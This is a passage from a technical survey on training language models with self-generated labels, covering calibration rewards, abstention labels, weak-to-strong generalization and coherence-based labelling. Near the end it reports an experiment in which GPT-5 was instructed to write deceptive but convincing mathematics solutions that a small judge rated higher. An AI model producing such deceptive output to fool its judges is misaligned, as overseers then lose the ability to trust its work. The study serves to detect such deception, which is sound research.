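This kind of favouritism matters less for constitutional AI and self-rewarding models. Both methods compare two replies from the same model, so neither can win because of who wrote it. The judge may still miss flaws in either reply, and the control suggests that this is the more common problem. Self-preference is a greater danger when a model compares its own replies with human ones, or when it scores a benchmark that includes its imitators.

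### Practice in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models with judgments based on written documents, which are now much longer than 16 principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. According to the announcement, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including suitable responses, rankings of possible responses, and conversations in which the constitution is relevant.

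OpenAI described its version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model receives the relevant parts of a written safety specification, reasons about how they apply to a request, and then answers it. A second model, which also has the specification, scores the results. OpenAI fine-tunes the first model on the best results with the specification removed from the prompt, so that the model has to learn the specification's content. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the second model again scores answers against the specification. This part of the training needs no human-written answers or human labels.

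In constitutional AI, the principles appeared only in the prompts used to create the data. Deliberative alignment also trains the model to recall the rules and reason about them when it answers. Neither company's account compares its method with human judgments of the same replies, so the accounts show what developers do, but not whether the model's labels are better than human ones.

People still write and revise the documents, and Anthropic still had human preference labels of the quality it uses for released models when its researchers tested the self-labelled Claude assistant. Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that a judge's biases carry over to the model it trains, and that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

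*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most of the major papers on learning from human feedback don't say how often their annotators agreed with one another. A developer would need that figure to judge whether a model applies a principle as well as people do.

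## Teaching a model how confident to be

A sufficiently expert and patient person could have produced every label discussed so far. Confidence is different because the right label is a fact about the model. Suppose a model attempts Arnel's pencil problem ten times and gives the gold answer, 5, in six of them. An annotator who knows only the gold answer can't tell that the model should be 60% confident.

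A model can't learn how confident to be by copying people, because it is good at different things. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at multiplications like 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied human confidence, it would be underconfident on the quiz and overconfident in its arithmetic.

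A model has good calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Researchers often score confidence with the Brier score, which is a squared error:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states 0.6 for Arnel's problem, the penalty is 0.16 in six cases out of ten and 0.36 in the other four, for an average of 0.24. If it states 1.0, the average is 0.40. For a true success rate p and a stated confidence c, the formula is

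expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when the model states its true success rate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

A model's confidence can be calibrated without being very informative. Suppose a model always solves one problem and solves another 20% of the time. If it states 60% for both, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, and its average penalty is 0.24. Stating 100% and 20% reduces the penalty to 0.08. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One such measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

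### Labels from the model's own record

A developer can make a confidence label by sampling several answers from the model, scoring them against the gold answer, and using the share that are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), with 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which trains the model towards predicting a 67% chance that it knows the answer. The model makes this prediction from the question alone.

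The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how it did on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. A higher AUROC and a lower Brier score are better.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
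| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On story completion, the trivia-trained model's confidence had a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always stating 50%. It gave low predictions for nearly everything. On arithmetic, its confidence was already generally higher on the questions it got right, but its percentages were badly off until it had trained on similar questions.

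The model used information in the prompt when predicting whether it knew an answer. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. When they put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question, its estimate rose to 78%.

The model may have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size and design but different original training data. On trivia questions that only the first model got right, its average predicted chance of being correct was 46%, compared with 41% on questions that only the second got right. The second model showed a similar gap in favor of the questions only it got right. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Both predicted the first model's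 successes equally well (AUROC 0.863), and the second predicted its own slightly better than the first did (0.872 against 0.846). So the models probably learned mostly how hard questions are in general, which an outsider could also learn from enough of a model's results.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a number after each answer. Their labels were cruder, because each was GPT-3's accuracy on a whole type of question. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. They trained it on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%, and then tested it on two unfamiliar sets of questions.

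The method clearly helped on one of the two tests. That test had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and GPT-3's median accuracy was 65%. Its stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.220) than always stating the single figure that worked best in training (0.341). On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant figure (0.153) and worse than the probability that the untrained GPT-3 assigned to its own answers (0.104).

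*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model to minimize the Brier score. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals its true success rate, so the developer only has to mark each training answer right or wrong and doesn't need to estimate a success rate first.

### Correct answers that the model doesn't know

Ordinary fine-tuning also affects confidence. If a gold answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, training on that answer teaches the model to assert something it has no basis for. Researchers had long suspected that this encourages hallucination, in which a model makes up plausible but false statements.

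Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on a PaLM 2 model with questions such as who founded an organization. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It usually did best on held-out questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing those facts from the training set made almost no difference to its performance at that point.

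Later in training, after 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts had learned them all, but its accuracy on other questions had fallen from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread to other kinds of question, so training on correct gold answers about where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming founders.

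The most useful gold answers were those the model gave only some of the time. Training on them produced 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training on facts the model already knew reliably.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. It would then make the same kind of blind guess on new unfamiliar questions. To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones set to B half the time and C the other half. The less familiar the subject of a new question was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability between B and C.

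This suggests labeling unfamiliar questions "I don't know". Kang and colleagues trained three models on trivia. The first was trained only on gold answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not matched to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that response about equally often whether or not it could answer the question. To teach a model when to abstain, a developer therefore has to attach these labels to questions that are unfamiliar to the model.

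Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on a training set of half known and half unknown facts. At the best stopping point, the model trained on gold answers got 43.0% of the test questions right. The relabelled model answered only 58.7% of the questions but got 61.8% of those right. Across all the questions, relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22%, but it also reduced right answers from 43% to about 36%. With longer training, the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, while the accuracy of the model trained on gold answers fell to 38.8%. These results come from a single model.

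*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had the model answer each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the gold answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Across three Llama-type models, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons of average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident about are the correct ones. On one set of questions with false premises, a 7-billion-parameter model refused to answer 97% of the time after R-Tuning, compared with 18% after ordinary fine-tuning.

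This method still trains the model on unfamiliar answers, which Gekhman's results suggest is risky. The risk was probably small here because the model trained for only one pass through the data.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing both reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model can never score higher by saying "I don't know" than by guessing.

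The simplest change is to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3, and abstaining earned 0. Answering then scores better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The model learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed instead.

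Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence with each answer, and subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

For a true success rate p and stated confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². For Arnel's problem, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 1.0. Because p² rises with p, becoming more accurate also increases the model's expected reward.

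They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. The table gives accuracy in percent and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns are averages over six benchmarks not in the training data.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA error | Other accuracy | Other error |
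|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It was only slightly better than training a second model to judge the first one's answers, but it doesn't require running two models. On unfamiliar tasks, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, which is too much for a user to rely on the exact number.

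The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier penalty alone, the best strategy is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, which has no penalty, while an honest attempt at Arnel's problem has an expected penalty of 0.24. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with only the Brier penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

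They also tried a reward for correctness with twice the usual Brier penalty. An honest attempt with probability p of success then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model scores better by giving up on hard questions. On a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Some of the model's replies were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer who wants a cautious model might accept this, but on a set of difficult mathematics problems the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers. With Damani's original weighting, accuracy stayed within about two points of ordinary reinforcement learning on every dataset.

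*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from users' different confidence thresholds. Each user wants an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds their threshold, and averaging the reward over all thresholds gives correctness minus the Brier penalty. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that the model states while it is still reasoning. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated model may still make many avoidable mistakes if its confidence never affects which answers it gives.

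### Confidence from agreement alone

All these rewards require gold answers for scoring. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration as an exception because a model can't tell on its own which of its answers are correct. Mistakes in the answer key therefore become mistakes in the confidence labels. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that scoring by exact match can reject a valid answer that is missing from the key. If a model is right 90% of the time but a third of its right answers are marked wrong because of their wording, it will learn to state 60% confidence.

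Some methods avoid gold answers by using agreement among a model's sampled answers as the confidence label. If six out of ten answers to a question are the same, the label for that answer is 60%. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on such labels improved calibration on reasoning problems.

*R-Tuning* compares confidence labels based on agreement among a model's own answers with labels based on gold answers. In a second version of the method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and added "I am unsure" to the half of the questions on which the answers varied most. This version scored higher than the one that sorted questions by gold answers in 8 of 12 comparisons. But it used ten samples per question, while the gold version used one. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, a single answer gives the label "unsure"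 40% of the time. A fairer test would have scored all ten samples against the gold answers. Both versions also trained on the gold answers themselves, so even in the second version, only the confidence labels came from the model.

Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. If all ten answers to Arnel's problem are 4, the agreement label is 100% and the true success rate is 0%. Confident errors like this also make a majority vote dangerous as a reward.

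Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in each of 15 further samples. They used four models and two sets of questions to test several ways of telling these errors from correct answers. One was semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

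This failure occurred partly because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. But *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did not select for agreement and still found an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where many questions invite a popular misconception. It is more worrying that, as Qwen and Llama models grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this trend continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of the total.

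Gold answers help detect these repeated errors. A small classifier trained on gold answers to detect them from the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, so that activity contains some information about the errors that agreement misses. A second model can also help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a classifier that used a second model's activity improved detection for all four models.

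### Text for compressing a model

"Calibration data" can also mean text used to compress a model, which is an unrelated use of the term. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). To limit the damage, many methods first run a small sample of text through the model and measure its internal activity. This text normally comes from the web, but the model could write it instead.

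*Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) compared these options for five models and four compression methods. Each sample had 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. The ordinary text came from web pages or Wikipedia, and each model generated its own text without a prompt. The researchers then averaged the compressed model's accuracy over a range of standard tasks.

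Self-generated text matched or beat the better of the two ordinary sources for Gemma 2B and Phi-2 with all four methods. For OPT 6.7B, it was within 0.1 points of the better source. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it was behind by 0.1 to 1.0 points every time.

Phi-2 gained the most, scoring 56.4% after one kind of pruning with its own text and 54.3% with web text. Much of Phi-2's original training text came from GPT-3.5, so web pages may represent it poorly. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that a model's own text works well because it resembles what the model trained on. The choice of text matters less for quantization, where even random tokens usually lower the score by only about a point compared with ordinary text. With pruning, random tokens lowered Llama's score by up to 7.5 points, but its own text was still slightly worse than web text.

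## When a student can become more accurate than its labels

In several experiments, a model became more accurate than its training labels. Llama's first guesses on GSM8K were barely better than chance, yet bootstrapping from them worked almost as well as using gold labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed its original majority vote. Wrong labels must sometimes do less damage than one would expect from how many there are, and the damage depends largely on which examples are mislabeled.

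### Independent and shared errors

Suppose five annotators each label examples correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three err on the same example, so it is right 84% of the time. If all five err on the same examples, they always agree, and the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

A single student can get the same benefit from a large training set. Suppose the set has 100 groups of 11 very similar examples, such as rewordings of one question, with one label per example. A student that gives the same answer to every example in a group fits the labels best by choosing the group's most common label. If each label is independently right 70% of the time, the most common label is right in about 92% of groups. But if the labeller gets 30 whole groups wrong and the other 70 right, the student gets those 30 groups wrong too.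 A student that memorizes each label separately is 70% accurate in both cases.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this contrast with simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activity to judge answers to science questions. The labeller could use only some of the measurements available to the student, so the student could copy it exactly, and the student did little better than the labeller. When the researchers instead flipped some gold labels at random to match the labeller's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the output of a labeller that the student could copy. The student then recovered roughly the labeller's original accuracy, which means it averaged out the random errors but kept the labeller's own errors.

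Random errors did more harm than ICM's errors in Llama's prompts, but a prompt may hold too few examples for them to cancel out.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the person:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels for half of a dataset. This was the weak supervisor.
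2. The supervisor labelled the other half.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to estimate the best score the student could reach.

They then calculated the share of the gap that the student had recovered. The formula is the same one that Shrivastava and colleagues later used, except that it takes the supervisor's accuracy as the starting point. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the gold-trained copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer.

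| Task | Share recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Preferred replies | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

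Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the training did not always help. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The extra loss term lets the student trust its own prediction over the label:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

Cross-entropy (CE) penalizes the student for giving low probability to the target. The student's own verdict is its current probability rounded to True or False, with the cutoff set so that half of each batch counts as True. For the largest students, the weight α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

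The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student gives it 80%, which rounds to True. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning would have pulled the student down towards 30%, but this target makes it slightly more confident in its original answer. The extra term would also reinforce a wrong answer, much as majority voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. For smaller students, the extra term slightly reduced accuracy.

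The term worked mainly by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. With ordinary fine-tuning, students facing a wide gap often improved at first and then got worse as they learned those mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 more points of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required gold labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train so long that it overfits the supervisor's labels.

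Burns and colleagues also made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding its verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the extra term. The student still had all its knowledge, but repeating the supervisor was now the easiest way to fit the labels.

The language results may be too optimistic because the GPT-4 models had probably been trained on human answers to similar questions. An experiment with images avoids this problem. AlexNet, an older image classifier that was 56.6% accurate, labelled pictures for a student built on DINO, a model trained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy. Training on gold labels gave 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and gold-label training.

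Results from 2026 suggest another reason for caution about the share recovered, which is measured from the supervisor's accuracy, not from what the student could already do with a good prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues found that even random labels in Llama's prompt produced more than half of the gain that gold labels did on three tasks. Burns's student models may likewise have closed some of the gap by learning what the task was, and fairly poor labels would be enough for that. Burns and colleagues also found that, for their largest models, a prompt with five gold-labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

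### When similar examples correct wrong labels

The grouped examples above assume that every group has its own set of labels. Real examples form a web instead, in which each resembles a few others. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, worked out when correct labels can spread through such a web and replace wrong ones. They treat two images as neighbours if small changes, such as cropping, could make them nearly identical. Their main assumption, called expansion, is that any fairly small set of images from one class has a larger set of neighbours in that class:

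probability of the set's neighbourhood ≥ c × probability of the set, with c above 1

They also assume that few neighbours belong to different classes and that training pushes the model to give neighbours the same label. They prove that, under these conditions, a model trained on imperfect labels can become highly accurate.

Suppose a labeller calls 20 out of 100 cat photos "dog", and c is 3. The 20 photos and their neighbours must then include at least 60 cat photos, at least 40 of them correctly labelled. If a model treats neighbours alike, calling all these photos "dog" contradicts at least 40 labels, while calling them all "cat" contradicts only 20, so the model fits the labels better by correcting the mistakes.

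Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended this reasoning to a weak labeller that leaves some examples unlabelled. They tested it on film reviews with a crude rule, which labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly, so it may learn nothing else. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A scathing review that uses "incredible" sarcastically should still have an embedding similar to those of other scathing reviews.

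The table gives error rates in percent. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Labels from the rule | Student, on reviews with a label | Student, on reviews without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| Positive | 33 | 35 | 29 |

The student corrected more than half of the errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also learned to classify reviews that contained neither word, or both equally often, though it had not trained on any such reviews.

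Lang and colleagues' theorem correctly separates the two classes. If we leave out a term for reviews whose paraphrases the student labels inconsistently, it guarantees that

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + labels' error × (1 − 1.5c)

Here c measures how well paraphrases connect the correctly labelled reviews to the mislabelled ones. If the student is right about some share of the correctly labelled reviews, the paraphrases of those reviews must reach at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. For negative reviews, the researchers estimated c at 0.85, and the student disagreed with 12% of the labels. The formula then limits the student's error to 9%, below the labels' 11%. For positive reviews, they estimated c at 0.50, and the student disagreed with 29% of the labels, which gives a limit of 37%, above the labels' 33%. A tighter version of the theorem lowers the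 limit for negative reviews to 5%.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small task, and the approximate search for c could have missed a poorly connected set of reviews. Measuring c also requires knowing which labels are wrong.

Expansion plausibly explains why bootstrapping can start from poor guesses if the errors are scattered among similar examples. It can't explain why Qwen3-1.7B improved after training on 32 competition problems for which almost every label was wrong. Lang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong, and those problems had hardly any correct labels to spread.

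### When disagreement measures the gain

Burns and colleagues noticed that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, although a larger model should be better able to copy them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this kind of disagreement into a formula. They proved that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

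where the misfit is how far the trained student remains from the supervisor's labels. All three quantities are average squared differences, so the result is for tasks that predict a number. The student must choose the function closest to the labels from a fixed set, and that set must be convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in it is also in it. This holds when fine-tuning adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. Finally, the correct function must be in the set.

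Suppose pencils cost £2 a box, but the supervisor gives the price as £4 for one box and £4 for two. The student can only learn a fixed price per box, and the price that best fits these labels is £2.40, so it predicts £2.40 for one box and £4.80 for two.

| | One box | Two boxes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct price | £2.00 | £4.00 | – |
| Supervisor | £4.00 | £4.00 | 2.0 |
| Student | £2.40 | £4.80 | 0.4 |

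The student's misfit with the supervisor is 1.6, exactly the reduction in error. The student improved because it could not express the supervisor's mistake. Geometrically, the student is the point nearest the supervisor in a set that also contains the truth. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem to show that this point can't be further from the truth than the supervisor is.

Now suppose the shop has a special offer, and the correct price really is £4 for either one box or two. The supervisor is right, the student still learns £2.40 per box, and the same misfit of 1.6 is now the student's error. Charikar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the roles of their strong and weak models. The disagreement then measured the loss in accuracy instead of the gain. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of a disagreement whether the student or the supervisor is right. In another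 test, the larger model had little pretraining data and learned a worse representation than the smaller one, so it was not the better student.

The researchers also tried the formula on real data about how readily chemicals dissolve in fat. They trained the same student with eight supervisors and picked the version with the smallest difference between the supervisor's error and the misfit. That version was the most accurate, but its error was 1.07, above the simple formula's maximum of 0.90. This is consistent with the full theorem, which adds terms for limited data and for a student that can't represent the truth exactly. Choosing a version this way also requires knowing the supervisor's true error, which takes some gold labels.

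Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They also proved a similar guarantee for cases where the set of models a student can learn isn't convex. This guarantee applies to blends of several student models and includes an extra error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

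This theory fits Burns's results much better than it fits self-training. If a model can reproduce its own labels exactly, the misfit is zero, and the improvement the theorem guarantees is also zero. Any gain from self-labels must then come from how the model produced them, for example by comparing many examples or checking several answers.

### When checking is easier than writing

A model might recognize a good solution more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference as the generation-verification gap. When the model simply keeps the answers it approves of,

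gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to one problem and 40 are right. It approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 32 right solutions and 18 wrong ones. The approved set is 64% correct, compared with 40% of the original solutions, so the gap is 24 points. If the model then trains on the approved set and learns to match it, its accuracy should rise to about 64%. If it had approved right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the gap would have been zero and training would not have improved its accuracy.

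A model that is already right 99% of the time has a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement. In the example, this relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

In the experiments, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers to each question. The smallest models and Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less with almost every method of checking, even though they could solve some of the problems. On mathematics, when models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of pretraining computation, but the absolute gap did not. The gap was larger when a stronger model checked the answers and smaller when a stronger model wrote them.

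When a model repeatedly trained on answers it had approved, the gap shrank to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's size, and its answers became less varied. This is a good explanation for why gains from self-rewarding can fade. Filtering changes the model's answers without necessarily improving its judgment, so the model soon has few mistakes left that it can recognize.

Most models also failed to improve themselves on tasks that required retrieving information. For facts, this may be because checking who founded a company requires the same memory as naming the founder, whereas a mathematical answer can sometimes be checked by a different calculation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) examines the generation-verification gap for factual questions.

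The gap explains little about ICM, where the labels are True or False verdicts and the model has no easier check to use. It also can't account for Qwen's gains from coin-toss rewards, which involved no judgment of the answers. Song and colleagues warn that training can raise a score just by teaching the required format, so they measure the gap on the filtered answers before any training.

### Coherence as a short description

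ICM and bootstrapping choose labels that help predict one another. Qiu and colleagues explain the methods' success as a preference for answers with a short description. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. The negative of this logarithm is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code that gives more probable sets shorter descriptions.

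The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most probable answer to each question. In one of the paper's examples, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But 30% of people use mayonnaise on both, while only 17.5% combine mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both therefore takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. A method that looks for coherence can thus overrule a model's first answer to each question.

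The framework also covers debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and each revises its argument in response to the other. Qiu and colleagues show that debate is a search for coherence with just two answers.

A short description helps because there are few of them. If only a handful of simple labellings exist, one is unlikely to match many gold labels by luck and then fail elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a labelling's accuracy on N randomly chosen gold-labelled examples differs from its accuracy on the whole set by at most

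√[(2 × description in bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to each of 2,560 labels, given the earlier ones. Describing the labels then takes 389 bits. With 1,000 gold labels and a 5% chance of failure, the formula guarantees only that the two accuracies are within 63 percentage points of each other. If the model assigned 99% probability to each label, the description would take 37 bits and the margin would shrink to 20 points. The theorem gives a reason to prefer coherent labels, but it is much too loose to predict the accuracies that ICM achieved.

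It also requires gold labels, which ICM does not use. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model already contains the necessary supervision because it learned from a vast amount of human text. They conjecture, but have not proved, that maximizing coherence under such a model can be equivalent to balancing coherence against accuracy on known answers. They do prove that a particular worst-case guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They point out that this doesn't make coherence the best method in typical cases, and they have not compared coherence with other ways of favouring simple answers.

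Their experiments give modest support. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly rewrote its answer to each of 100 GSM8K questions, given its answers to the others. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average, about halfway through, but finding the peak requires gold labels, and the best of 40 noisy scores will overstate the model's accuracy. Accuracy on separate questions rose from about 30% to 40%. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% on GSM8K under different test conditions, so the method may mostly have recovered an ability the model already had.

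In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions did more to make one another predictable, and a score based on this separated the two groups better. GPT-5 had been instructed to deceive, however, and a mistake it made sincerely and consistently might be just as coherent as the truth.

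The theory explains why methods as different as ICM and bootstrapping give similar results, but it doesn't explain why correcting four labels in the survey answers for Nigeria made the whole set more accurate and less coherent.

### Errors that fit together

All these accounts rely on a conflict that training can use, such as a wrong label with correctly labelled neighbours, or a model marking its own solution wrong. Suppose a model outputs that Arnel's boxes hold 4 pencils each, but also calculates that he started with 50 pencils in ten boxes. These answers contradict each other, and training might resolve the conflict in favour of the right answer, 5. If the model always leaves out the ten pencils that Arnel kept, it will also calculate that he started with 40. Its answers then don't conflict, every sampled solution gives 4, and the model marks them all correct when it checks them.

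Without outside information, training can reorganize what a model has already learned, but it cannot identify an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose Ann founded a certain company in one world, Ben founded it in another, and the two worlds are otherwise the same. The model starts out identical in both and always names Ann as the founder. If the unlabelled questions and the random choices made during training are also the same, training produces the same final model in both worlds, and that model must be wrong in at least one of them. A better search or a larger vote would make no difference, because none of the training inputs depend on who founded the company.

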